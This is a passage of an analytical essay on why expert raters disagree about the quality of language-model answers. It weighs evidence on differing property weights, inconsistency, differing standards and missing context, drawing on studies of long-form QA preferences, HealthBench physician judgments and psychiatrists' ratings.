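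More generally, a sum describes a rater's preferences well only if how the rater trades some properties against each other does not depend on the rest. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain that with three or more properties, preferences fit some kind of sum exactly when this condition holds. A rater who prefers accurate answers to be detailed but wrong answers to be short violates it. Even when the condition holds, adding up scores from separate scales can rank options incorrectly. Smith and Dyer give the example of adding separate scores for length and quality of life when a person values years of life multiplied by their quality.

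Weights also change with the question. A doctor might want a short answer about what to do in an emergency and a thorough one about treatment options for a chronic disease. The weights should depend on how much the available answers differ, too. If they are all almost equally accurate, accuracy can't do much to separate them, however important it is in general. Decision analysts therefore expect a property's weight to grow with its range across the available options, when its scores run from the worst of those options to the best. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports experiments in which people who stated importance weights directly did not adjust them for the range. When a rater says "accuracy matters most," that may be true of answers in general but have little bearing on the two being compared.

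Finally, some people may not use a weighted sum at all. The Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?* describes an experiment by Brusovansky and colleagues in which people chose quickly between two job candidates. The researchers classified participants by strategy. One possible strategy was "take the best", which means choosing the candidate who is better on the most important property and looking at the next property only to break a tie. If Maria judged answers this way with completeness first, and Tom with conciseness first, they would disagree whenever the two properties favored different answers. This would happen in half of all pairs if the properties were uncorrelated and in 80% if their correlation were −0.8, so the weighted sum may understate how much disagreement different priorities can cause.

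In most of these cases, raters should not prefer opposite answers when one answer is at least as good as the other on every property. That answer can't fail a requirement that the other meets, and it can't lose on the most important property. Vetoes, minimum standards and "take the best" may still turn some of these pairs into ties.

### Fitting a weighted sum to real verdicts

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested how well a weighted sum predicts which of two long answers people prefer. They sampled 5,074 pairs from their dataset of 1.3 million preferences, which they had collected from several existing sources. About 70% of the sampled pairs came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the "preferred" answer was generally one that had a higher vote score despite being posted later. Only a small part of the sample came from experts.

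Jahan and colleagues used software to score each answer on nine properties. They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the differences between two answers' scores into a probability that people prefer one answer to the other. It correctly predicted 68.3% of the preferences in a held-out test set. GPT-4o, which read the answers themselves, correctly predicted 69.4%. The test set had at most about 1,400 pairs, so the gap is too small to show that GPT-4o predicts better.

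| Property | Fitted weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.591 |
| Completeness | 0.407 |
| Conciseness | 0.175 |
| Use of examples | 0.121 |
| Fluency | 0.092 |
| Factuality | 0.052 |
| Specificity | 0.042 |
| Grammar | −0.038 |
| Relevance | −0.308 |

In this model, an answer that is one point more coherent and otherwise equal has about a 64% chance of winning. A point of completeness counts more than twice as much as a point of conciseness, but the software measured conciseness by the density of content words, not by length.

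Factuality may have received a low weight because the two answers were often about equally factual, because readers didn't notice the errors, or because the software missed them, so the low weight doesn't show that people care little about truth. The negative weight on relevance is even less likely to reflect what people want, since few prefer a less relevant answer. Jahan and colleagues suggest that verbose answers scored well on relevance but lost anyway. Another likely reason is that the properties overlap. Language models scored relevance, coherence and completeness with similar instructions, and when scores rise and fall together, a regression can give one property too much weight and another too little.

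These weights are also pooled, so they may not describe any single person. If half the voters were like Maria and half like Tom, the regression would give completeness and conciseness equal weight, although no voter does. It would also predict badly, even though each voter follows a weighted sum perfectly. No single rule can match both raters on a pair where they disagree, so if they disagree on 56% of pairs, the best possible rule gets 72% of their verdicts right.

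An accuracy of 68.3% could therefore come from voters who weight the properties differently. It could equally come from inconsistent voters, inaccurate property scores, or preferences that aren't a weighted sum of those scores. To separate these causes, researchers need many verdicts from each rater and a record of who gave each one.

### Telling weights apart from other causes

*Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) reviews a tradition in psychology that splits agreement between two judges into parts. In the simplest version, the correlation between their judgments is the similarity of their policies multiplied by how consistently each judge applies their own. A policy here is mainly a set of weights. Judges with the same policy can still disagree because they apply it unevenly, which Dhami and Olsson call "false disagreement".

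False disagreement can be large. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a study of 16 insurance managers in which the most consistent manager scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If Maria and Tom had identical weights and were each that consistent, their totals would correlate at 0.49, and by the angle formula they would disagree on 34% of pairs. That is more than the 24% caused by their different weights when both are perfectly consistent.

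If raters reach different verdicts because they weight the properties differently, they should still agree on the score for each property. Maria and Tom both give A a 9 for completeness. If one of them had missed an error or held a stricter standard for completeness, their property scores would differ. This test works best when raters score the properties before choosing a winner, because someone who already prefers A may raise its scores to match that preference.

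Each rater's preference should also persist from one question to the next. When completeness and conciseness conflict, Maria should keep choosing the more complete answer and Tom the more concise one. Researchers can check this by estimating each rater's weights from some of their verdicts and using those weights to predict the rest. If Maria's own weights predict her verdicts no better than the group's average weights do, researchers have little reason to think she has different priorities. That result could also mean that her weights change with the question, so the test is fairest on similar questions.

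Disagreements should be concentrated in pairs where the properties conflict. With uncorrelated properties, Maria and Tom split on 48% of these pairs and on none of the others. If real raters split just as often when one answer is better on every measured property, either something other than weights is responsible or the researchers left out a property that matters. Some laboratory evidence suggests that correlations among properties affect agreement. In experiments that Dhami and Olsson review, people agreed more when the pieces of information they used were correlated, even though their policies had converged less.

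Experts splitting mostly on pairs where each answer is better at something is only weak evidence that they use different weights, because inconsistent raters would show the same pattern. In these pairs, the answers' advantages partly cancel, so their totals are close and a small slip can change the winner. If experts do use different weights, those weights should also predict which answer each expert chooses. If Maria chose the complete answer half the time and the concise one the other half, inconsistency would be the better explanation.

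People describe their own weights poorly, so asking raters for their weights is easier than estimating them from decisions but less accurate. In another study discussed by Doherty and colleagues, faculty members assigned salaries to profiles of their colleagues, and 40 of them also stated how much each factor counted. For all 40, weights estimated from some of their decisions predicted the rest better than their stated weights did. People may still recognize their weights when they see them. When 11 accounting students looked through 40 sets of weights estimated from choices among job offers, seven picked out their own.

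## Evidence that experts weigh answer properties differently

Two studies, from 2023 and 2026, compared experts' verdicts with their reasons or with their scores for particular properties. Both concluded that experts disagree partly because they weigh the properties differently. This is plausible, but neither study had several experts score the same answers property by property, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from weighing properties differently.

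### The 2023 study

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts through the freelancing site Upwork. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields, such as biology, economics or law. The experts compared pairs of answers to 140 questions from Reddit, 20 in each field. In 75 of the pairs, one answer came from a person and the other from text-davinci-002, a now outdated GPT-3 model. In the other 65, people wrote both answers.

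The experts had to choose one of two answers and explain their choice in a paragraph. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and gave 260 judgments in total. Pairs of experts agreed about 80% of the time, more often than in most recent comparisons of overall quality. Agreement was higher when both answers came from people, perhaps because one answer always had many more upvotes than the other.

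Three fields had only one expert, so disagreement could appear only in the other four.

| Field | Experts | Pairs with a unanimous verdict, out of 20 | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 15 | 0.65 |
| Biology | 3 | 13 | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 15 | 0.50 |
| Economics | 2 | 14 | 0.40 |

The unanimous counts in the table are reconstructed. Xu and colleagues later tested GPT-3 on the pairs that all the experts in a field had agreed on, after setting aside two per field as examples. Adding those two back to each field gives the counts in the table, which match the published kappas to within 0.02 if chance agreement is 50%. By this count, the experts split on 23 of 80 pairs, so any conclusion about why they disagreed is based on only those 23.

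Xu and colleagues give two of the splits as examples of experts valuing different properties. In one, the question was how a loudspeaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once. Answer B compared sound to ocean waves that meet and combine. One physicist rejected it because ocean waves are transverse (moving up and down) while sound waves are longitudinal (moving back and forth). The other physicist chose it because the analogy was vivid and easy to understand.

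If both physicists noticed the flaw, they probably weighted accuracy and clarity differently. But the second physicist may have missed it, or may have considered it harmless because both kinds of wave combine the way the answer described. The written explanations don't show which of these happened.

Experts can also have different reasons for the same verdict. Two biologists preferred the same answer about how the body makes sperm. One thought that both answers "state the same information almost word for word" and chose the one with the clearer example. The other thought the losing answer lacked detail. They disagreed about whether the answers differed in content, so experts who give different reasons don't necessarily weigh answer properties differently.

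### Experts and crowdworkers

Xu and colleagues also analyzed 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 from crowdworkers who had judged WebGPT, an OpenAI system that wrote answers from web searches. They recorded which properties each explanation mentioned and which ones decided the verdict. Experts mentioned factuality in 36 explanations and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness decided the verdict 12 times for experts and 6 times for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers were much more likely to base their verdict on conciseness or specific details. Both groups most often based their verdict on how easy the answer was to understand.

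These counts compare experts with crowdworkers, so they can't show whether experts differ from each other. Completeness might have decided 12 verdicts because a few experts always put it first, or because every expert puts it first when one answer leaves out something important.

Even the comparison with crowdworkers is weak. The two groups judged different questions, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and the crowdworkers could check claims against web documents. The experts' form listed points to compare, including factual errors, grammar, ease of reading and whether each answer covered all aspects of the question. It mentioned irrelevant information but not conciseness or level of detail. The form may therefore have created some of the difference between the groups.

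The experts also wrote longer explanations, averaging 174 words compared with 46 for the crowdworkers, so they had more room to mention any property. With only 50 explanations from each group, a gap as large as 12 to 6 would appear by chance about one time in five.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a larger dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA had more than 6,400 annotators compare answers and explain each choice in one or two sentences. The annotators who judged code had experience as software engineers, and 38.0% of their explanations contained a word about length or detail, such as "concise" or "thorough", compared with 31.3% for general questions. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to guidelines that told the engineers to check whether code had enough comments.

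Across the whole dataset, 31.2% of explanations contained a keyword related to length. In an earlier dataset without the sentence limit, the share was 46.5%, but the explanations were more than twice as long, so the higher share doesn't show that the earlier annotators cared more about length. The keyword counts also don't show whether annotators preferred shorter or longer answers, because "concise" and "thorough" count toward the same property.

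The judges' choices provide some evidence independent of their explanations. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the choices of the experts studied by Xu and colleagues on 68% of pairs. It would have matched the WebGPT crowdworkers' choices on 57% of pairs in which a model wrote both answers and 52% of those in which a person wrote one. This fits the idea that experts care more about completeness than crowdworkers do. But the two groups judged different answers, and the longer answers in the experts' set may also have been better in other ways.

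Another possibility is that crowdworkers care about accuracy as much as experts do but are less able to judge it. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to write some answers cautiously and others assertively, then had crowdworkers mark the errors. The researchers also carefully checked 300 answers themselves.

| Tone | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
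|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers missed most of the errors that the researchers marked, especially in assertive answers. The researchers knew what they were testing and don't present their own marks as unbiased, but the gap is large. In a related experiment, they fitted a regression to crowdworkers' overall scores. Factual errors received a low weight, perhaps because the crowdworkers had missed many of them.

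A cardiologist may reject an answer about heart drugs because of an error that a general practitioner doesn't spot. If researchers looked only at the two doctors' verdicts, the cardiologist would seem to care more about accuracy.

### Comparing experts' rankings with their own scores

Hwang and colleagues used a method that doesn't depend on explanations. Their five experts first ranked research reports overall. In two further settings, the experts scored each report's properties before ranking the reports. They marked irrelevant paragraphs and rated how fully the report covered what they expected, then picked five to eight central claims and checked whether the cited sources supported them. Scoring and ranking three reports took about 90 minutes, roughly twice as long as ranking alone.

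In the "near-expert" setting, four of the experts each chose five questions within or close to their expertise and judged reports on them. In the "deep-expert" setting, all five experts each wrote five questions about a topic they knew intimately and judged reports on those.

Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's rankings of the answers with the same expert's scores for the answers' properties. The rankings of one expert, whom they call FancyFox, most closely followed relevance and coverage, while those of another, WoolyCat, followed relevance and how well the sources supported the claims. Other qualities, such as organization and flow, mattered more to some experts than to others. The researchers conclude that much of the variation in preferences comes from experts' different ideas of a good answer.

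This evidence is more direct than the 2023 counts because it compares experts with each other and uses their own scores. But each profile is based on very few comparisons. Each expert produced 15 pairs per setting, so four experts had 30 pairs and the fifth had 15.

Five experts who weigh coverage identically could still appear to differ by chance. If they all prefer the report with better coverage in 60% of pairs, the highest and lowest observed rates would typically be about 21 points apart with 30 pairs per expert, and about 29 points apart with 15. The real margin is somewhat wider, because each ranking of three reports produces three pairs that aren't independent.

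The experts also judged different questions. Suppose the reports FancyFox read varied in coverage but all had good citations, while those WoolyCat read all had good coverage but varied in their citations. Coverage would then predict FancyFox's rankings and citations would predict WoolyCat's, even if both experts weighed the two properties the same way.

Hwang and colleagues already have data for a better test. In the first setting, two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions, and an automated judge scored every report on relevance, coverage and citations. If the work was evenly divided, each expert contributed about 240 pairs. Researchers could use the scores and some of an expert's verdicts to estimate that expert's weights, then check whether the weights predict the remaining verdicts. The main weakness is that the automated scores are a poor substitute for the experts' own.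 In the later settings, the automated judge and the experts agreed on relevance for only about half of the pairs.

In the two later settings, experts also seemed to judge properties differently when they knew the topic better. Agreement with the automated judge on relevance rose from 43.3% in the near-expert setting to 54.7% in the deep-expert setting, while agreement on whether the sources fully supported the claims fell from 63.3% to 53.3%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that experts who know the literature well have more specific expectations of how thoroughly a source should support a claim. If so, these experts are applying a stricter standard to source support rather than weighing it differently.

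With 60 comparisons in one setting and 75 in the other, either change could be due to chance. The deep-expert setting also differed by adding a fifth expert and replacing one of the report-writing systems.

Clearer evidence comes from a follow-up in which the experts reviewed 151 passages on whose relevance they had disagreed with the automated judge. In both settings, they firmly kept their own view only 15% to 17% of the time. In the near-expert setting they more often adopted the judge's assessment, while in the deep-expert setting they more often called the difference subjective. The difference between the settings was statistically significant (p = 0.004), though the passages came from only 20 reports. If an expert's view of relevance depends on how well they know the topic, a profile based on one set of questions may not describe how the same expert judges answers to another set.

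### How overall impressions affect property scores

People who like an answer overall tend to score it higher on each property, which psychologists call the halo effect. Hosking and colleagues tested for it by showing crowdworkers some answers that a model had written for a different request. These answers deserved low marks for relevance, but there was no reason to expect more false statements in them than usual. Although the crowdworkers were told to judge factuality regardless of the request, they marked these answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, but not as more repetitive.

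A halo effect could make experts who weigh properties differently appear to disagree about the properties themselves. Scoring the properties first, as Hwang and colleagues had their experts do, reduces this problem but also seems to change what people pay attention to. In Hosking and colleagues' study, some crowdworkers filled in a checklist of errors before giving an overall score, while others gave only the overall score. The checklist group's overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error.

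Something similar may have happened to the experts who ranked research reports. When they only ranked the reports, their verdicts matched the automated judge's coverage scores on 47.3% of comparisons and its citation precision scores, which measure the share of citations that support their claims, on 42.3%. After the experts had spent much of their time checking citations, their rankings matched the coverage scores only about 25% of the time, but matched the citation precision scores 53.3% of the time in the near-expert setting and 49.3% in the deep-expert setting. The questions also changed, so priming isn't the only possible explanation, but how an expert weighs these properties may depend partly on what the researchers have just asked about.

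Experts may be less prone to the halo effect than crowdworkers. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares how the two groups scored summaries on coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency with the source text. The crowdworkers gave a summary such similar scores on all four that they came "close to scoring a single item four times".

The experts' scores formed two groups. Scores for coherence and relevance tended to match, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52, as did scores for consistency and fluency, at 0.43. Alpha between the groups was slightly negative, which could mean that more coherent summaries were less fluent, or just that some properties got higher scores than others overall. Either way, the experts clearly distinguished between properties that the crowdworkers treated as nearly the same.

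### Weights fitted to individual judges

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a direct test of whether experts weigh answer properties differently, but it mostly used automated judges. It collected 50,013 pairs of answers and had 21 language models choose the better answer in each. Each model also compared the two answers on 87 properties, such as clarity and level of detail, judging one property at a time and seeing the answers in both orders. Every comparison was a separate request, so a model's earlier verdict on a pair couldn't influence its later scores.

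Cao and colleagues then fitted a weighted sum of property scores to each model's verdicts. Each model's weights were stable, with a reliability of 0.911 to 0.986 when they fitted two halves of its data separately. Weights from different models correlated at only 0.609 on average. This difference remained when they used the same property scores for all the models, so it reflects different priorities and not just different views of the answers.

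The models often agreed about the properties even when they chose different winners. On one question about home workouts, 19 models split 8 to 11 over which answer was better. All 19 judged answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight judged A more insightful. Across the collection, pairs of models that preferred opposite answers agreed on 85.9% of property comparisons.

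That figure overstates the agreement because it excludes every comparison in which either model was undecided or changed its verdict when the answers switched places, leaving only 22% of comparisons. When Cao and colleagues counted "undecided" as a third label, kappa was lower for the properties (0.425) than for the overall verdicts (0.491). Agreement was also much lower on some important properties. Models that chose different winners agreed about factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

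The study also included seven human raters, who judged 23 pairs of answers. On the 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed, two raters chose the same winner 57.6% of the time but agreed on 92.8% of property comparisons. When they chose opposite winners, they still agreed on 89.9% of these comparisons. Undecided verdicts are a smaller problem with the human raters, because they gave usable comparisons about 94% of the time.

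This is the best evidence so far that people can see the same differences between two answers and still prefer different ones. But Cao and colleagues picked pairs whose differences were easy to inspect, and asked about only two or three properties for each pair. They didn't estimate weights for the human raters, and 23 pairs would have been too few to do so. They do cite a 2025 method by Movva and colleagues that learns weights for individual annotators.

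Peer review provides evidence from a large group of experts, although they judge papers instead of machine answers. Kitch and Shah (*Learning What Evaluators Value*, 2026) studied reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, then gave an overall rating. Kitch and Shah estimated how reviewers as a group turned the three scores into a rating and measured how far each review departed from that rule. Under a simplified model of how the conference makes decisions, removing these departures would change nearly 16% of the decisions.

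Kitch and Shah take this as a sign that reviewers have different preferences, but some of the departures must have other causes. A reviewer may have considered something outside the three scores or chosen a rating carelessly.

Fitted weights can also be misleading. Kitch and Shah prove that if preferences don't follow a weighted sum and some combinations of scores are rare, a regression can get the order of importance backward. For example, it may give accuracy more weight than completeness when the expert cares more about completeness.

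### A study that could settle the question

None of these studies estimates how much weight each expert gives to each property of an answer from experts' verdicts on the same answers. A study that did would need about ten experts in one field, all judging the same pairs of answers, so that researchers couldn't mistake a difference in the experts' questions for a difference in their weights.

To detect differences in how experts weigh answer properties, each expert would have to judge far more than 15 or 30 pairs. Suppose one expert prefers the more complete answer 60% of the time and another does so 75% of the time. Each would have to judge about 150 pairs to give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The experts who ranked research reports for Hwang and colleagues took 45 to 50 minutes per set of three and earned about $31 an hour. Each set contains three pairs, so 150 pairs would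 take around 40 hours and cost about $1,200 per expert. Shorter answers would cost less to judge.

Small samples also cause a technical problem. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) estimated six weights for each simulated annotator from 20 comparisons. With so few comparisons, some set of weights may fit every choice perfectly. An ordinary regression then increases the weights without limit, because larger weights keep raising the predicted probability of the observed choices. The study prevented this by penalizing large weights. The penalty also pulls the estimates toward zero, which could make experts look more alike than they are.

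Researchers could avoid much of the halo problem by editing an answer and having experts choose between the two versions. They might shorten the answer without removing any claims, add a relevant point, or insert a factual error. They would then know how the versions differ without asking those experts. Experts might overlook an inserted error, so the researchers should ask after the last verdict whether they noticed it. Edited pairs are somewhat artificial, so the study should include ordinary pairs too.

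For the ordinary pairs, other experts in the field could score the properties. Some experts give higher scores than others or use more of the scale, and the analysis has to allow for this. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of clinicians' judgments about mental health care, gives each clinician an offset for general harshness and a slope for how widely they spread their scores. Asking experts which of two answers is more complete, instead of asking for a score, would avoid most of the problem.

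Experts should also judge some pairs twice, several days apart, to show how consistent they are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68.0% of the time. They were choosing the answer they would rather receive, not judging as experts. But if experts were equally inconsistent, two with identical priorities would also agree only about 68% of the time, close to the 70% agreement that studies of experts typically find.

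With these data, researchers could estimate each expert's weights from half of the pairs and test whether those weights predict the expert's judgments on the other half better than the group's average weights do. If they do, and if they also predict which experts will disagree on which pairs, the experts have different priorities. The share of those disagreements that the weights predict correctly, beyond what chance would produce, would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences in weights.

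## Disagreement that does not come from weights

Two experts who give every property the same weight can still prefer different answers. One may be stricter about what counts as safe, picture a different patient or overlook a mistake. An expert may also disagree with a verdict they gave last week. Researchers can tell some of these causes apart by checking whether a disagreement lasts and whether it depends on the case.

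### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two coauthors use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in professional judgments and divide it into three kinds. Level noise is a lasting difference in overall strictness, as when one physician passes 85% of answers and another passes 70%. Pattern noise is a lasting difference in how people respond to particular cases, so two physicians might each pass 80% of answers but not the same 80%. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times.

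Different weights cause pattern noise. Over many pairs, Maria, who puts completeness first, and Tom, who puts conciseness first, would each choose answer A about half the time, but for different pairs. Differences in taste, specialist knowledge and how experts read a question can also cause pattern noise, because they can last from day to day and matter more in some cases than in others. So finding pattern noise doesn't show that weights are the cause.

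Level noise affects scores more than pairwise comparisons. A physician who takes a point off every answer still prefers the same answers, so experts can disagree more in their scores than they would in choosing the better answer.

Pattern noise seems to be common in medicine. The review *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* covers 14 studies and identifies pattern noise in seven. None of the 14 discussed noise directly, so the reviewers had to work out which kind each had measured.

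### Different standards for one property

Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists score 360 language model responses to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and other mental health problems. Each psychiatrist scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight properties, using a written description of each level. They had also spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practice ratings, but they still agreed poorly. The ICC for a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, so less than a third of the variation on any property came from real differences between the responses.

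The raters agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the model's limits and advises professional help. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. In a later interview, Rater C explained that a high score required the response to remind the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, which few responses did. Rater A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy, and mostly gave scores of 3, 4 or 5.

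The written descriptions of the scores allowed both readings. A 2 means the response has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 means it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. A response that recommends seeing a doctor, diagnoses nothing and doesn't identify itself as an AI fits half of each description. The two psychiatrists could agree about everything in such a response and still score it 2 and 4. Jafari and colleagues see a conflict over what AI should do in mental health care. The interviews support this, but clearer descriptions might have removed some of the disagreement.

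Rater C's nearly constant scores lower the ICC in two ways. They barely distinguish between responses, so they can't match the distinctions the other psychiatrists made. They are also much lower on average, and this form of the ICC counts differences in strictness as error. The average score for boundaries was 3.82 for Rater A, 3.54 for Rater B and 2.13 for Rater C. If the variance of each psychiatrist's own scores was typically between 0.5 and 1, removing the differences in strictness would raise the ICC from 0.087 to between 0.16 and 0.23. That is still poor, so strictness explains only part of the low ICC.

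Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as systematic disagreement worse than chance. But alpha can be negative even when raters don't rank the responses in opposite orders. If two raters gave every response a 4 and a third gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though none of them preferred any response to another. Jafari and colleagues note that when Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. This adds little, because Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses.

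Rater C's strictness would affect few pairwise comparisons. A strict standard can change the winner only when one answer meets it and the other doesn't. If researchers paired the 360 responses at random, Rater C's boundary scores would be equal in at least 85% of pairs. Suppose one answer reminds the user that it comes from an AI, and the other doesn't but is warmer. Rater A might find both adequate on boundaries and choose the warmer one. Rater C might choose the one with the reminder, even if both psychiatrists give boundaries and empathy the same weights.

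The raters also described different priorities in the interviews. Rater A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a cold response may drive away a person who needs help. Rater C emphasized the user's culture and stage of development. Raters A and B were mainly describing weights, whereas Rater C's insistence on a reminder is a standard for one property. Rater C's concern with culture is harder to classify, because none of the eight properties specifically covered culture.

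In principle, a psychiatrist's weights shouldn't affect the score for a single property, but they can when an overall impression influences that score (the halo effect). Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.40 for Rater A, which suggests that Rater B was partly scoring an overall impression. With only one psychiatrist for each orientation, the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from weights and how much from standards.

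Jafari and colleagues' description of Rater C as consistently demanding depends on reading two of the scales backward. In the written descriptions of the scales for severity and likelihood of harm, 5 is the safest score, but the results section treats higher scores as more harmful. Jafari and colleagues therefore conclude that Rater C, who averaged 4.73 and 4.78 on these scales, saw the most danger, when according to the written descriptions Rater C saw the least.

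The descriptions are almost certainly correct. All three psychiatrists averaged about 4 or higher on both scales, so if 5 meant the most harm, they would have considered the typical response dangerous. Rater C was therefore strict about boundaries and empathy but lenient about harm.

The psychiatrists disagreed somewhat more about responses to suicidal thoughts than about responses to ADHD. Their scores differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk, which would be another difference in standards.

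Clinicians can agree much more closely about suicide risk. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions of safety. Their reliability, corrected for chance, was 0.77. Their structured rubric and check-ins during the study may have helped. The conversations may also have differed more in quality than the psychiatrists' responses did, which would raise reliability.

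Some of the clinicians' remaining disagreements were large. The most common kind in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, 63 of 229, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". A slight difference in strictness is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. One clinician may have noticed a warning sign that the other missed, or the two may have disagreed about what a good response required.

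Ratings by experts other than the three psychiatrists have also shown low reliability. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each transcript of an AI counselor talking to a simulated client. The ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four scales and only 0.03 on a fifth, which covered how the counselor handled resistance to change. The simulated clients put up little resistance, so the experts had hardly anything to rate on that scale, and its low ICC reflects the transcripts more than the experts' standards.

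### Borderline answers and missing context

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, scores models' answers against criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments from 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, then decided whether the answer met it. Physicians who judged the same case disagreed 22.5% of the time.

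These physicians judged one criterion at a time, so they didn't have to decide how much one property should count against another. They still disagreed on more than a fifth of cases, which means weights can't be the only reason experts disagree. Some criteria may have required a little weighing of their own, since three language models classified about 70% of them as calling for a value judgment rather than a factual or procedural check. But the share of value judgments in a criterion, together with the lengths of the criterion and the answer, explained only 1.2% of the disagreement.

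Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the physicians' verdicts into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician judged the answer | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The 2.4% is level noise, which is variation in how strict physicians are on average. Most physicians were about equally strict, and leaving out the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

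Borgohain and Mariathas overstate pattern and occasion noise by attributing the 81.8% to it, because their calculation had no term for the individual answer. Some answers meet a criterion and others don't, and when physicians agree on which ones do, that variation isn't noise.

The rate of disagreement allows a rough correction. If a "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0, the variance between two physicians is 0.5 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. Pairs of physicians disagreed on about 22% of cases, so the average variance within a case is 0.11, or about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves a little under 60% for pattern and occasion noise. Real differences between answers judged on the same criterion account for about 23%.

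Some of the noise comes from raters applying different standards to particular criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas accounted for each physician being strict on some criteria and lenient on others, these differences explained about half of the variation they had first attributed to the criteria, or roughly 8% of the total. That is more than three times the share explained by differences in overall strictness. Rater C showed a similar pattern, being strict about boundaries and lenient about harm.

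The small share for physicians has no bearing on whether their weights differ. If Maria and Tom gave overall verdicts in such an analysis, each would choose answer A half the time. The analysis would therefore find no difference between them as raters, although they disagree on 24% of pairs. It would put all their disagreement under "everything else", together with any inconsistency.

HealthBench can't separate different weights from inconsistency, because 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians and no physician judged the same case twice.

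Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. They disagreed on 38.5% of cases among answers that met the criteria less than half the time, and on 1.9% among answers that met them more than 94% of the time. This is partly arithmetic, since an answer has a 50% pass rate whenever two physicians disagree on it. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded each case from the estimate of its answer's quality, quality explained 3.0% of the disagreement instead of 8.3%.

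Physicians with slightly different standards can reach opposite verdicts on borderline answers. If one physician requires a score of 6 out of 10 to call an answer complete and another requires 7, they disagree only about answers that score at least 6 but below 7. A physician's own inconsistency also matters most near the threshold, where a slight change of mind can reverse the verdict.

Pathologists also disagree about biopsies. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists' agreement on breast tissue was 75.3% overall but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous.

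Missing information also makes disagreement more likely. Borgohain and Mariathas compared groups of HealthBench conversations that physicians had sorted, in a separate process, by whether they involved uncertainty and whether more information could reduce it.

| Type of conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds of disagreement, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 1 |
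| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Suppose someone asks whether it's safe to take ibuprofen for back pain but doesn't mention their age, other medicines or kidney disease. One physician may picture a healthy young adult and another an older patient on blood thinners. They could then disagree on whether the answer gives enough warning, even if they would treat any actual patient the same way. Rater B described this problem to Jafari and colleagues, saying that the same response might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that each psychiatrist has to imagine who will read it.

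Genuine medical ambiguity may cause less disagreement because physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good answer should say so. The analysis didn't test why the two kinds of uncertainty had different effects.

The comparison also doesn't prove that missing context caused the extra disagreement, because some of it may come from criteria that are hard to apply. HealthBench applies partly different criteria to these groups of conversations. For example, a criterion about asking for missing information makes sense only when information is missing. Across the whole benchmark, physicians disagreed most on the group of criteria about seeking context, at 30.0%.

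Missing context accounts for at most a small part of the disagreement. The type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Medical specialty explained no more, as none of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a statistically significant difference.

### Unclear requests, taste and missed errors

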